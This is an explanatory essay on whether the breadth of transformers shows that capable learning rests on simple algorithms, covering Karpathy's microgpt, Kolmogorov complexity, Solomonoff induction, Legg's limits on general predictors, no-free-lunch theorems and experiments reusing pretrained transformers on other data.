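# Does the generality of transformers show that capable learning rests on simple algorithms?

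## The argument from generality, and four things that could be simple

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes the weights on examples until the function's outputs are close to the right ones. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating between languages. With modest changes to the design, transformers have since learned to write prose and computer code, recognise images, play games, predict the shapes of proteins and prove theorems.

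Some researchers infer from this breadth that capable learning rests on a simple algorithm, and that training fills in the details. Others hold that training builds a vast, complicated collection of special-purpose machinery. The two groups often disagree less than they seem to, because "simple" can describe the training code, the trained model, or some part of that model.

### How a transformer learns

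In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted a transformer and everything needed to train it into 200 lines of plain Python. The program learns from a list of 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones.

Text enters a transformer as tokens, units of text that each have a number. In microgpt the tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. For each token the program looks up a list of 16 numbers (a vector) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The first of two operations, attention, then moves information between positions. The program computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, scores how well the current query matches the keys so far, and mixes the values in proportion to the match. In Karpathy's example, the query at the second "m" of "emma" might come to match vowels, so that information flows in from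 the "e". The second operation, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms each position's vector on its own. Large transformers alternate the two operations through a hundred layers or more, while microgpt has a single layer. The program turns the final vector into 27 probabilities, one for each token that could come next.

The weights are the numbers that all these steps multiply by. Microgpt has 4,192 of them, and they start out random. Nothing in the code specifies which letters tend to follow which.

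The program adjusts its weights by gradient descent. It takes a name, predicts each letter from the ones before it, and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next letter, averaged over the name. A model that always gave the correct letter probability 1 would have a loss of zero. For every weight, the program works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Karpathy's toy example is L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient for a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. Where one operation feeds into another, the program multiplies the rates along the path. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next name. Microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which adapts the step to each weight's recent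 gradients. After 1,000 steps the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37, and the program produces names like "kamon" and "vialan".

A commercial language model differs from this in many ways. It has hundreds of billions of weights, trains on trillions of tokens using thousands of processors for months, and then goes through more training on curated conversations and on its own scored answers. Karpathy thinks none of this alters the core algorithm, and a comment at the top of his file reads "Everything else is just efficiency." The comment is fair about the algorithm but less fair about the result, since a model trained on first names could not translate Russian, however long it trained.

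### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument from generality runs:

1. One short piece of code, given different data, learns very different tasks.
2. Nobody programmed the details of how to do those tasks.
3. So whatever makes the system capable must be simple.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the capability comes from the algorithm people wrote and not from what the system learned from its data. People who make the argument differ widely in how much of this they accept.

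Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put it most boldly in an essay of September 2024, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* quotes: "humanity discovered an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". (Taken literally, this runs into a theorem of Shane Legg's, by which no short program can learn to predict every predictable sequence.)

The best-known statement of this view is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The hypothesis is that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a very large scale. In the strong version, once somebody has found an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour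 is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. The weak version, which Branwen attributes to the DeepMind of the time, would require a much longer recipe. Scale still matters, but researchers also have to invent the right algorithms one by one, roughly as if rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote down a similar idea in 2017 under the name "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and still held it in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026). The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors related to numerical stability. Two of the seven are properties of the data, the one ingredient that is clearly not simple.

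In *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Numendil (2022) drew a bolder inference, about the inside of the trained network. The post started from experiments in which transformers trained on text went on to do unexpectedly well at offline reinforcement learning, which means learning to act from a fixed record of past decisions. Numendil reasoned that if training on Wikipedia helps with that, some of what the network has learned must be general enough to serve both tasks. Numendil also guessed that well-trained transformers all occupy the same small region of the space of possible weights, whatever their task, and that most of training is spent reaching it. Today's huge models would then contain "a sparser, far more efficient architecture trying to get out". Numendil expected this architecture to be simple as well, partly because the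 human genome has little room for complex mental priors. The post is labelled "speculative", and the transfer from text to decision-making doesn't show that what the two tasks share is simple. They could share a compact procedure, but they could equally share a large stock of parts that happen to be useful in both.

### Four candidates for "simple"

At least four different things might be the simple one:

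- The learning recipe: the architecture, loss, optimiser and training code, before any data has gone in.
- The trained model: the architecture together with its learned weights.
- The mechanism: the computation that a trained model uses for one kind of task, such as adding numbers.
- The in-context learning procedure: whatever a trained model does when it picks up a new task from examples in its input, with its weights unchanged.

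Small edits to microgpt show how much larger a trained model can be than its recipe. One line of the file sets the width of the vectors to 16. Changing that to 1600 adds two characters and increases the number of weights from 4,192 to about 31 million. Also changing the number of layers from 1 to 48 adds one more character and brings the total to about 1.5 billion weights, close to the size of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training a model of this size in plain Python would take far too long, but practical training code is not much longer than microgpt. Willison (2023) describes Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models of this family, as about 600 lines. At 100 characters a line, that is under half a million bits of code. At 16 bits each, 1.5 billion weights take up about 24 billion bits, about 50,000 times as much.

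Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, drew the same contrast for image recognition, where under 100 lines of code produce a network with millions of weights. They proposed that the network is complex because much of what a capable system has to know consists of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates these facts, so the system has to learn them from the world and use capacity to store them. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had reached a similar position from the engineering side in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and for that reason urged researchers to build in only general methods for finding such contents. In both accounts, simple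 learning methods are compatible with complex learned contents.

Whether a mechanism is simple depends heavily on the task. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. For Go, nobody has found a compact way to judge a position at a glance, and after any small set of rules there always seem to be many more that would improve play. Arithmetic looks more like tic-tac-toe. Branwen conjectured that a network begins by memorising sums, since tens of thousands of stored answers take no more room than a general method of addition. Memorising every sum in an internet-sized body of text would take far more room than the general method, so with enough data the simplest model that predicts the sums "just is arithmetic".

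Every mechanism in a trained model could well be short while the model as a whole is enormous, because there are so many mechanisms. Branwen appears to believe this. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen described learning as a search over programs of various lengths and said that "there is no general master algorithm", only "a tremendous number of special cases" that brains and networks learn. So Branwen, who proposed the scaling hypothesis and might be expected to argue most strongly for simplicity, holds that the training recipe is simple but the trained model is not.

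In-context learning is a separate matter. Amodei recalls giving an early language model a list of house prices and floor areas it had never seen and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data. The model's weights stayed fixed, so gradient descent played no part. Hastings, a reader commenting on Numendil's post, emphasized that gradient descent needs billions of examples, while learning from a prompt can work with about five. A trained model could contain a short, general procedure for learning from examples alongside a large store of facts. Another commenter, zoop, pointed out that Numendil had combined storing knowledge compactly with acquiring it from little data, though either can happen without the other. Children learn to speak without reading terabytes of text, which is relevant to how much data learning requires but does not show how many bits the resulting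 knowledge takes up.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Comparing lines of code with numbers of weights is a crude way to compare complexity. A billion weights that all equal zero are not complex, and researchers have often compressed real networks well below their nominal size, as Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. The standard theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object and then stops, with no limit on its running time.

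The first of three example strings, each 10,000 binary digits long, is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. It comes from Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A one-line loop of about 40 characters prints it, so its complexity is a few hundred bits at most. For a string twice as long, only the count in the loop changes.

The second string records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. There are 2 to the power 10,000 such strings, but fewer than 2 to the power 9,990 programs shorter than 9,990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

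The third string is the first 10,000 binary digits of pi. It looks as patternless as the coin tosses, but its complexity is small because a short program can compute pi from an infinite series, and telling the program where to stop takes only about 14 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that complexity grows at most with the logarithm of the length for both pi and the repeating string, while for nearly all random strings it is about equal to the length.

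Learned weights also look like noise, but the case of pi shows that this is weak evidence of complexity. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed (microgpt fixes its seed at 42) can regenerate the weights, so a trained model's complexity cannot exceed the combined length of those ingredients by more than a constant. For a language model this limit is too high to be of much use, because the data run to trillions of tokens. It is very low for a network that learns Go purely by playing against itself, since there are no outside data and the rules of Go fit on a page. By Kolmogorov's measure such a network is simple, however many weights it has. Perfect play at Go is also simple by this measure, because a short program could in principle search every possible game. Lillicrap and Kording's claim about Go is true of fast methods, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores speed.

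The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a constant. A Java translator written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for a string, will print that string. The LISP complexity is therefore at most the Java complexity plus the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. The same reasoning works in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can decide the outcome for short ones, as Grünwald warns, and a learning recipe is short. Python's own interpreter is far longer than microgpt, and a language with a built-in "train a transformer" command would shrink the whole recipe to almost nothing. People who call the recipe simple are relying on the fact that ordinary programming languages were not designed around transformers. The choice of language matters much less for a trained model, which is billions of bits long.

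A worse defect of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. If this second program is 50,000 bits long, plus 20 bits for the number one million, then a program of 50,020 bits prints a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. If the second program is longer than a million bits, a larger target number restores the contradiction, because writing down a number n takes only about log n bits.

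We can still approach the true value from above by running all programs side by side for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. That length can only fall, and it eventually reaches the true value. But Vitányi's *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that no general method can determine how close the current estimate is, since a shorter program may still be running. In the dispute over transformers, this means that a short program that does the same job as a trained model would prove the model is simple, but failed attempts at compression can't prove it is complex, because they don't rule out a better attempt.

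In practice researchers settle for description length under a more limited code, for which they can calculate it. The basic form is the two-part code, which encodes a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H, for a total of L(H) + L(D|H) bits. Grünwald's tutorial gives the example of a string with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. For 10,000 digits, stating the number of 1s takes about 14 bits. Given that proportion, an efficient code uses about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits for the string, so the total is well below the 10,000 bits of the raw string. Richer hypotheses take more bits to state but reduce the bits needed for the data. A polynomial that passes through every point on a graph leaves no errors to encode, but its coefficients take up so many bits that a simpler curve with small errors usually gives a shorter total.

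Shaw and colleagues set out the same scheme for neural networks. Alice and Bob both have a set of inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the matching outputs. She sends a trained model first, and then the outputs in a code based on the model's predictions:

total bits = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h)

Here h is the model's setting of its weights, X the inputs, Y the outputs, and p the probability that the model gives to those outputs. The last term is the ordinary training loss, summed over the data and measured in bits. The term before it is the number of bits needed to describe the model, which depends on α, a probability distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. Using 16 bits for every weight amounts to one choice of α, and it takes more bits than necessary if the weights contain regularities that a better code could exploit. Any figure for the size of a trained model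 in bits is therefore an upper limit. A better choice of α may lower it, but Shaw and colleagues note that no computable measure of description length can be smaller than Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant.

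## What theorems say about general predictors

Part of this dispute is about how much a short program can learn to predict, and Kolmogorov complexity makes that a question with a mathematical answer. A language model is a predictor because it outputs probabilities for the next token. The script that trains it is also a predictor if we feed it data and ask for predictions along the way. The theorems are about sequences of 0s and 1s, but they also cover text, images and game records, since computers store all of these in binary.

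### Solomonoff induction

The best-known ideal predictor dates from 1964, when Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed predicting with all possible programs at once. To predict the next bit of a string x, we ignore every program whose output does not begin with x. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and we add up the weights:

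M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability of a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with a 1. Suppose two programs were left, a 20-bit one that continues with 0 and a 30-bit one that continues with 1. The shorter program would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, and the method would give the 0 a probability of about 99.9%. In reality infinitely many programs are always left, including some that store the whole string and then continue with anything, but those are long and have little weight.

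The definition takes only a few lines, but it comes with a strong guarantee. If some program of L bits generates the data, that program alone contributes 2^(−L) to M(x), however long x grows, so the method's total log loss never exceeds L bits. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least one bit of loss. On a sequence that a 1,000-bit program generates, this can therefore happen at most 1,000 times. A similar bound holds for sequences that involve chance. As *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) puts it, a learner that finds the truth on its own makes a total error no larger than the number of bits a teacher would need to state it.

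No computer can run this method, because a program that is still running might still print a matching string, and no general procedure can rule that out. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the predictions are even harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity. Estimates of M(x) and of Kolmogorov complexity never get worse as the programs run longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, so its estimate can rise or fall, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

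*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) recounts a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the original version of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a simple rule that covers only part of the data. A variant that rescales the predictions so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one does learn such rules.

### A sequence that defeats the predictor

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program can have nearly the same reach as this short definition. His standard for success is generous. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always guesses the next one. It can use as much time, memory and data as it needs. It learns a sequence if every guess is right from some point on, however many mistakes it makes before then.

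We can defeat a predictor by repeatedly running it and writing down the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Before any data there is a tie, so it guesses 0 and we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and we write 0. That restores the tie, and the same two steps repeat. The result is 101010…, about the simplest pattern after a constant string, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

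We could switch to a predictor that repeats the bit from two places back and guesses 0 for the first two bits. It learns 101010…, but the same procedure produces 11001100…, on which it is always wrong. A third predictor could learn both sequences, but the procedure would produce another that it always gets wrong.

The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that run it and flip its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that outputs probabilities does no better than chance if the program always picks the bit with the lower probability. Sterkenburg traces the idea to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal rule of inductive reasoning. Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because no program can run it.

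### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg's main theorem follows quickly. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence ω that we build to defeat it, so the complexity of ω must be above n. But that complexity is at most the predictor's own plus a constant c:

n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

So a predictor that learns everything up to complexity n has a complexity of at least about n itself.

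The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also constructed a predictor that learns all these sequences and is only slightly more complex than n bits. Some programs of up to n bits print bits forever, and the rest eventually stop. The predictor's code includes h, the number of programs that print forever. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It picks the first of these whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next bit. A program that eventually stops can cause wrong predictions only until k reaches the length of its output. After all such programs are excluded, only the h that print forever remain, and enough data will rule out those whose output differs from the sequence. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so writing down h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, and the rest of the code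 has a fixed length.

Almost all of this predictor's length is therefore the number h, which contains no facts about any particular sequence. It supplies the answer to a question about which programs run forever, and Legg points out that a predictor can't learn this kind of information just by observing the sequence. Lillicrap and Kording had in mind a very different kind of complexity, made up of facts about balloons and clowns that a system picks up from the world.

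Legg also found a limit on what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold, which Legg estimated at around 1,000 bits. For any n above it, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to state n, yet it would print a predictor of complexity at least about n, which is impossible for large n. Legg inferred that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

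### The training script and the trained model

Karpathy's microgpt becomes a predictor in Legg's sense if we let it train on the bits so far and then output the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. Its code fixes the random seed, so the same data always lead to the same guess. A program that runs microgpt and writes the opposite of each guess is only a few lines longer than microgpt, and microgpt guesses every bit of its output wrong. More data would not help, because the sequence never ends and microgpt already trains on every bit so far. A bigger network would not help either, because widening the vectors a hundredfold adds only two characters to the code, so a program of almost the same length as before would still produce a sequence it always gets wrong. The same argument applies to any practical training script. For example, a script of half a million bits can't learn every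 sequence of complexity up to a million bits.

A trained model is a different predictor from the script. Its weights are fixed, and it learns only in context, from its input. It can be far more complex than the script because it can absorb information from the training data. Legg's theorem therefore allows that a trained model may be able to learn a much wider range of sequences in context than the script can. Complexity alone is not enough, since a model with billions of random weights would be very complex but would predict nothing. A network that learns purely by playing against itself gets no information from outside, so it remains subject to roughly the same limit as its script.

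Some AI safety researchers suggest that a learner can start as a short algorithm but becomes more complicated as its predictions approach the best possible. As it learns, it compresses more and more of the world's regularities into its internal state. A perfectly compressed file has no patterns left, so that state would eventually look like noise. If so, someone might write a short, elegant program for intelligence and still be unable to understand the system it becomes. A theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum loosely supports this view: for some problems there is no best program, because every program that solves the problem has a much faster alternative.

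The picture is plausible but largely intuition, and Legg's theorem supports it less than it seems to. The bits in Legg's predictor encode the number h, which could not be learned from any amount of text, whereas a language model's bits come from text. The weights of present models are also some way from random noise, since researchers can compress them well below their nominal size.

### Which sequences need a complex predictor

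Legg's theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and a complex sequence isn't necessarily hard to learn. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, after getting about half of the first million bits wrong. If the million tosses repeat forever instead, a short program that looks for repetition can learn the sequence, along with every other repeating sequence. The program needs memory for the repeated block, but its code stays tiny. Similarly, a short training script can produce an enormous store of facts because it copies them from the data.

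The sequences that do need a complex predictor take an enormous amount of computation to generate. Legg proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the data. Eventually the search includes the program that generates the sequence, and the data have ruled out every wrong program before it. The flipping procedure still produces a sequence this predictor cannot learn, but that sequence exceeds the time limit because computing each bit requires running the whole search.

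By the 300th bit, that limit allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. If any program generates the data that people collect, it surely does so within the limit. So Legg's theorem does not show that a predictor for real data has to be complex. If we consider only program length, the result even favours the argument from generality, since one short program could in principle learn every pattern we are likely to meet.

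This predictor would take too much computation to be practical. After only 100 bits, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, more than 10^60 steps in total. It may also need a lot of data to rule out the wrong programs. Legg concluded that a useful theory would have to limit the computing time of both the predictor and the process that generates the data, and perhaps also account for how quickly the predictor learns. He expected this analysis to be much harder.

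The flipping procedure still works when computing time is limited, because flipping a bit takes almost no computation. Anyone who can run a practical transformer can generate a sequence that defeats it, with only slightly more work than the transformer needs to make its own guesses. But such a sequence is tailored to one predictor, and ordinary data such as books and photographs are not produced that way. Performance on real tasks therefore depends on what ordinary data are like, which is also the question that the debate over no-free-lunch theorems leads to.

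### No free lunch, and the reply from Occam's razor

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to rule out general learners even more directly. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learner has the same average performance on unseen cases across all possible problems.

The reason is simple counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a function takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to some number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. The other sixteen values are unknown, so 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to each possible value, so if all functions are equally likely, the three examples don't help the learner guess. Most people would guess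 0, assuming the function is f(x) = x, but the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after dividing by 19 fits the examples just as well and sends 0 to 9.

Experience with earlier problems doesn't get around this, because choosing a learner for its past success is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that are each born with a random function of this kind and die when they give a wrong answer. After three days, all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, when the test is a new number, only one in 19 of them survives. Natural selection produces better guesses only if the first generation already contained some functions more often than others.

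Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a second version of the theorem that doesn't use an average. For every learner, there is a problem on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. Similarly, in Legg's proof, every predictor has a sequence it fails to predict.

The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe that if all histories of the sky's colour were equally likely, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Treating all functions as equally likely amounts to assuming that the world is noise, because almost all functions are incompressible. Following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, Lattimore and Hutter gave simple functions more weight, using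 a version of Solomonoff's weights, and proved that some learner then does better than chance.

They rightly call this first result "extremely weak", since their learner gets its advantage by guessing that labels that have all been 1 so far will stay 1. They also prove a more informative theorem about a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. Suppose the true function has a complexity of K bits, and the learner sees labels for a random fraction θ of n inputs. When θ is small and n is large, the learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is below roughly 2K/(θn). For a 500-bit function and a million inputs, a tenth of them labeled, this bound is 1%.

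The examples have to be well spread, though. Suppose the label of a four-digit binary number is its first digit, and the learner sees only numbers that begin with 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", and the learner gets every remaining number wrong. This learner is incomputable, like Solomonoff's method.

Researchers can test whether real problems are compressible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, trained networks on images and on tables of data from various fields. They then compressed the networks and counted all the bits needed to recover the labels, which meant adding up the bits for the network, the code and the corrections for the network's errors. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much,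 so we can firmly reject the idea that these problems are a uniform sample.

Goldblum and colleagues also proved that when labels are random, the number of bits a classifier saves compared with guessing is almost certainly no more than about the length of its own description, so it has to store whatever it gets right beyond chance. They argue that neural networks tend toward compressible functions, as the real world does, and that this match is why one architecture can work in so many fields.

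Goldblum and colleagues think that people add very little information when they choose a suitable learner for each problem. Picking one learner out of 100 million takes only 27 bits. If we choose the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples, its error rate on them will be less than 3.4 percentage points from its true error rate, with a probability above 99%. They also mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits in 280 characters.

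The reply answers the no-free-lunch theorems, but it changes the argument from generality. A short recipe can work for many tasks if they share structure that suits its bias, so its success is evidence about the tasks as well as the recipe. Being able to represent many functions does not make a system a general learner. With the right weights, a transformer can emulate any program of bounded length and running time, but training still has to find those weights. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even histograms can approximate any function, though they are hardly a general method of learning.

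### Does Solomonoff induction justify a preference for simplicity?

The philosopher Sterkenburg thinks Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't explain why simple hypotheses would deserve more weight. The proof that the method's predictions converge on the right ones requires only that the true program have some positive weight. We could give half of the total weight to a million-bit program and tiny amounts to the short programs, and the method would still converge on the right predictions for every computable sequence. It is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, and Sterkenburg sees no clear role for simplicity in that.

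The weights do affect how soon the method gets things right. The limit of L mistakes holds for a program with a weight of 2^(−L), and a smaller weight raises the limit. But Sterkenburg also objects that the programming language determines which hypotheses count as simple. The constant by which two languages can differ doesn't answer this objection, because for any particular sequence we can choose the languages so that the constant is as large as we like. Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer one language over another.

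Sterkenburg argues that treating the method as an ideal for learners to approximate is nearly empty advice, because any computable predictor, however bad, can qualify as an approximation. We can design a universal language, and set limits on program length and running time, so that this predictor is the only program left within the limits. The flipping procedure also defeats every computable approximation, so none keeps the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) likewise warns that the convergence theorem applies to the incomputable ideal and does not automatically carry over to transformers.

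In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues nevertheless tried to train networks to learn in context roughly as Solomonoff's method does, using the output of randomly generated programs. They reasoned that a network which minimises its loss over many kinds of sequence ends up predicting with a weighted mixture of them. If the sequences come from random programs, with short programs the most common, the ideal mixture is Solomonoff's.

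Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what happens when training falls slightly short of that ideal. If the network's total log loss per sequence is η bits too high on average, its extra prediction error is at most about η when averaged over tasks in the proportions of the training data. On a single task of complexity K, however, the extra error can be as large as η times 2^K, up to a constant factor. For example, suppose a rare task begins with a string that has a probability of one in 2^20, about one in a million. If a network replaced its next 10,000 predictions after that string with coin flips, it would be useless for that task, but its average loss would rise by less than 0.01 bits.

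This is a more realistic worry than Legg's defeating sequences, because a model can do very well on benchmarks that average over many tasks and still fail badly on an unusual one. The same learning method can also learn different tasks reliably depending on the mixture of examples in its training data. Li and Teng prove that if a family of tasks makes up 1% of the training data, the multiplier for that family is around 100 on average, instead of 2^K.

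Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction but give up the idea that simplicity is absolute, accepting that any set of preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. They replace it with *accessibility*, which depends on what a learner already has available. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. They give Solomonoff's method access to all such background information and prove that a rival can outpredict it only to the extent that the rival's code contains additional information about the data. For example, a program that happens to include next year's sports results would do better, but nobody can write that program now.

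This is a good answer to the complaint about arbitrary languages, because any language we have access to becomes part of the background. But it does not make the method computable, and the paper describes the evidence that present AI systems resemble the method as preliminary. Every learner we can build still has a particular bias, which suits some kinds of data and not others. Sterkenburg advises finding out what that bias is and when it is appropriate.

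Accessibility also affects what we mean by calling the transformer a simple recipe. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that the architecture is easy to reach today but would have seemed inaccessible in 1960. They add that perhaps even Plato could have found it with unlimited computing power. They leave open how much of its design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is a historical accident.

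## How far one architecture reaches, and what else could explain it

In most fields where transformers have succeeded, researchers trained a new network from scratch on that field's data. These successes show that the learning recipe is general, but they don't show that the trained models have anything in common. A more direct test of whether they do is to train a network on one kind of data and reuse it on another.

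### Reusing a language model on images and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, started with a version of GPT-2 that has 12 layers and 124 million weights. They froze the attention layers and the multilayer perceptrons. For each new task they trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position vectors and some numbers that rescale the vectors between operations. For recognising small photographs, they trained about 107,000 weights, or 0.086% of the network. Only the frozen attention layers could move information between positions, so the network had to combine the parts of an image using attention weights learned from text.

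Two of the seven tasks used strings of bits. One was to recall one of five long strings from a copy with about half its bits hidden, and the other was to mark the places where two short strings differ. A third task, ListOps, consists of nested calculations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, one of which is the smaller of two others. Three used images: handwritten digits, photographs in ten categories, and the same photographs in grey, fed in one pixel at a time. The last task was to assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds from its amino acid sequence.

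The frozen language model solved both bit tasks perfectly. It scored 98.0% on digits, against 99.1% for a transformer with all its weights trained on the task. On proteins it scored higher than the fully trained transformer, 12.7% against 9%. Lu and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the layers perform computation that is "agnostic to the modality", meaning that it works on any kind of data.

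Much of this result came from one setting. The learning rate fixes the size of each step in gradient descent, and Lu and colleagues had used the same rate, 0.001, for nearly every task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with rates from a millionth to a hundredth, and ran each setting three times. They also fixed a software error that had cut off the longer ListOps problems and dropped the closing brackets, which made those problems impossible to solve. On the pixel-by-pixel photographs, any rate below 0.001 would have reversed the original conclusion. With the best rate for each network, the test accuracies in per cent were:

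| Network | ListOps | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Trained on text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, then all trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Trained on text, then all retrained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The frozen language model outperformed the frozen random network on all four tasks, so something useful carried over from text. But it did worse on all four than a model trained from scratch in the ordinary way, by more than 11 points each on ListOps and the photographs. When all the weights could change, starting from the language model improved the score by nearly 6 points on the pixel task and slightly on digits, and made no clear difference on the other two.

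The benefit of training on English may have had little to do with language. Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the bit-recall task, whose strings are random, and froze it. Its accuracy on digits was 97.8%, compared with 91.7% for a frozen random network and 98.0% for the one trained on English. Perhaps recalling strings trains attention to match and copy, or perhaps any training leaves the weights at a more convenient size.

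On the protein task, however, earlier training on bits or images gave lower scores than random weights, and only training on text helped. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both are sequences of discrete units with a kind of grammar. The evidence for this attractive idea is thin, because it rests on a difference of three or four points in one experiment, and Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the protein task.

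### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer, DeepMind's Gato, to do 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning images, holding conversations, navigating simulated buildings and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They chose a size of 1.2 billion weights so that Gato could control a robot in real time.

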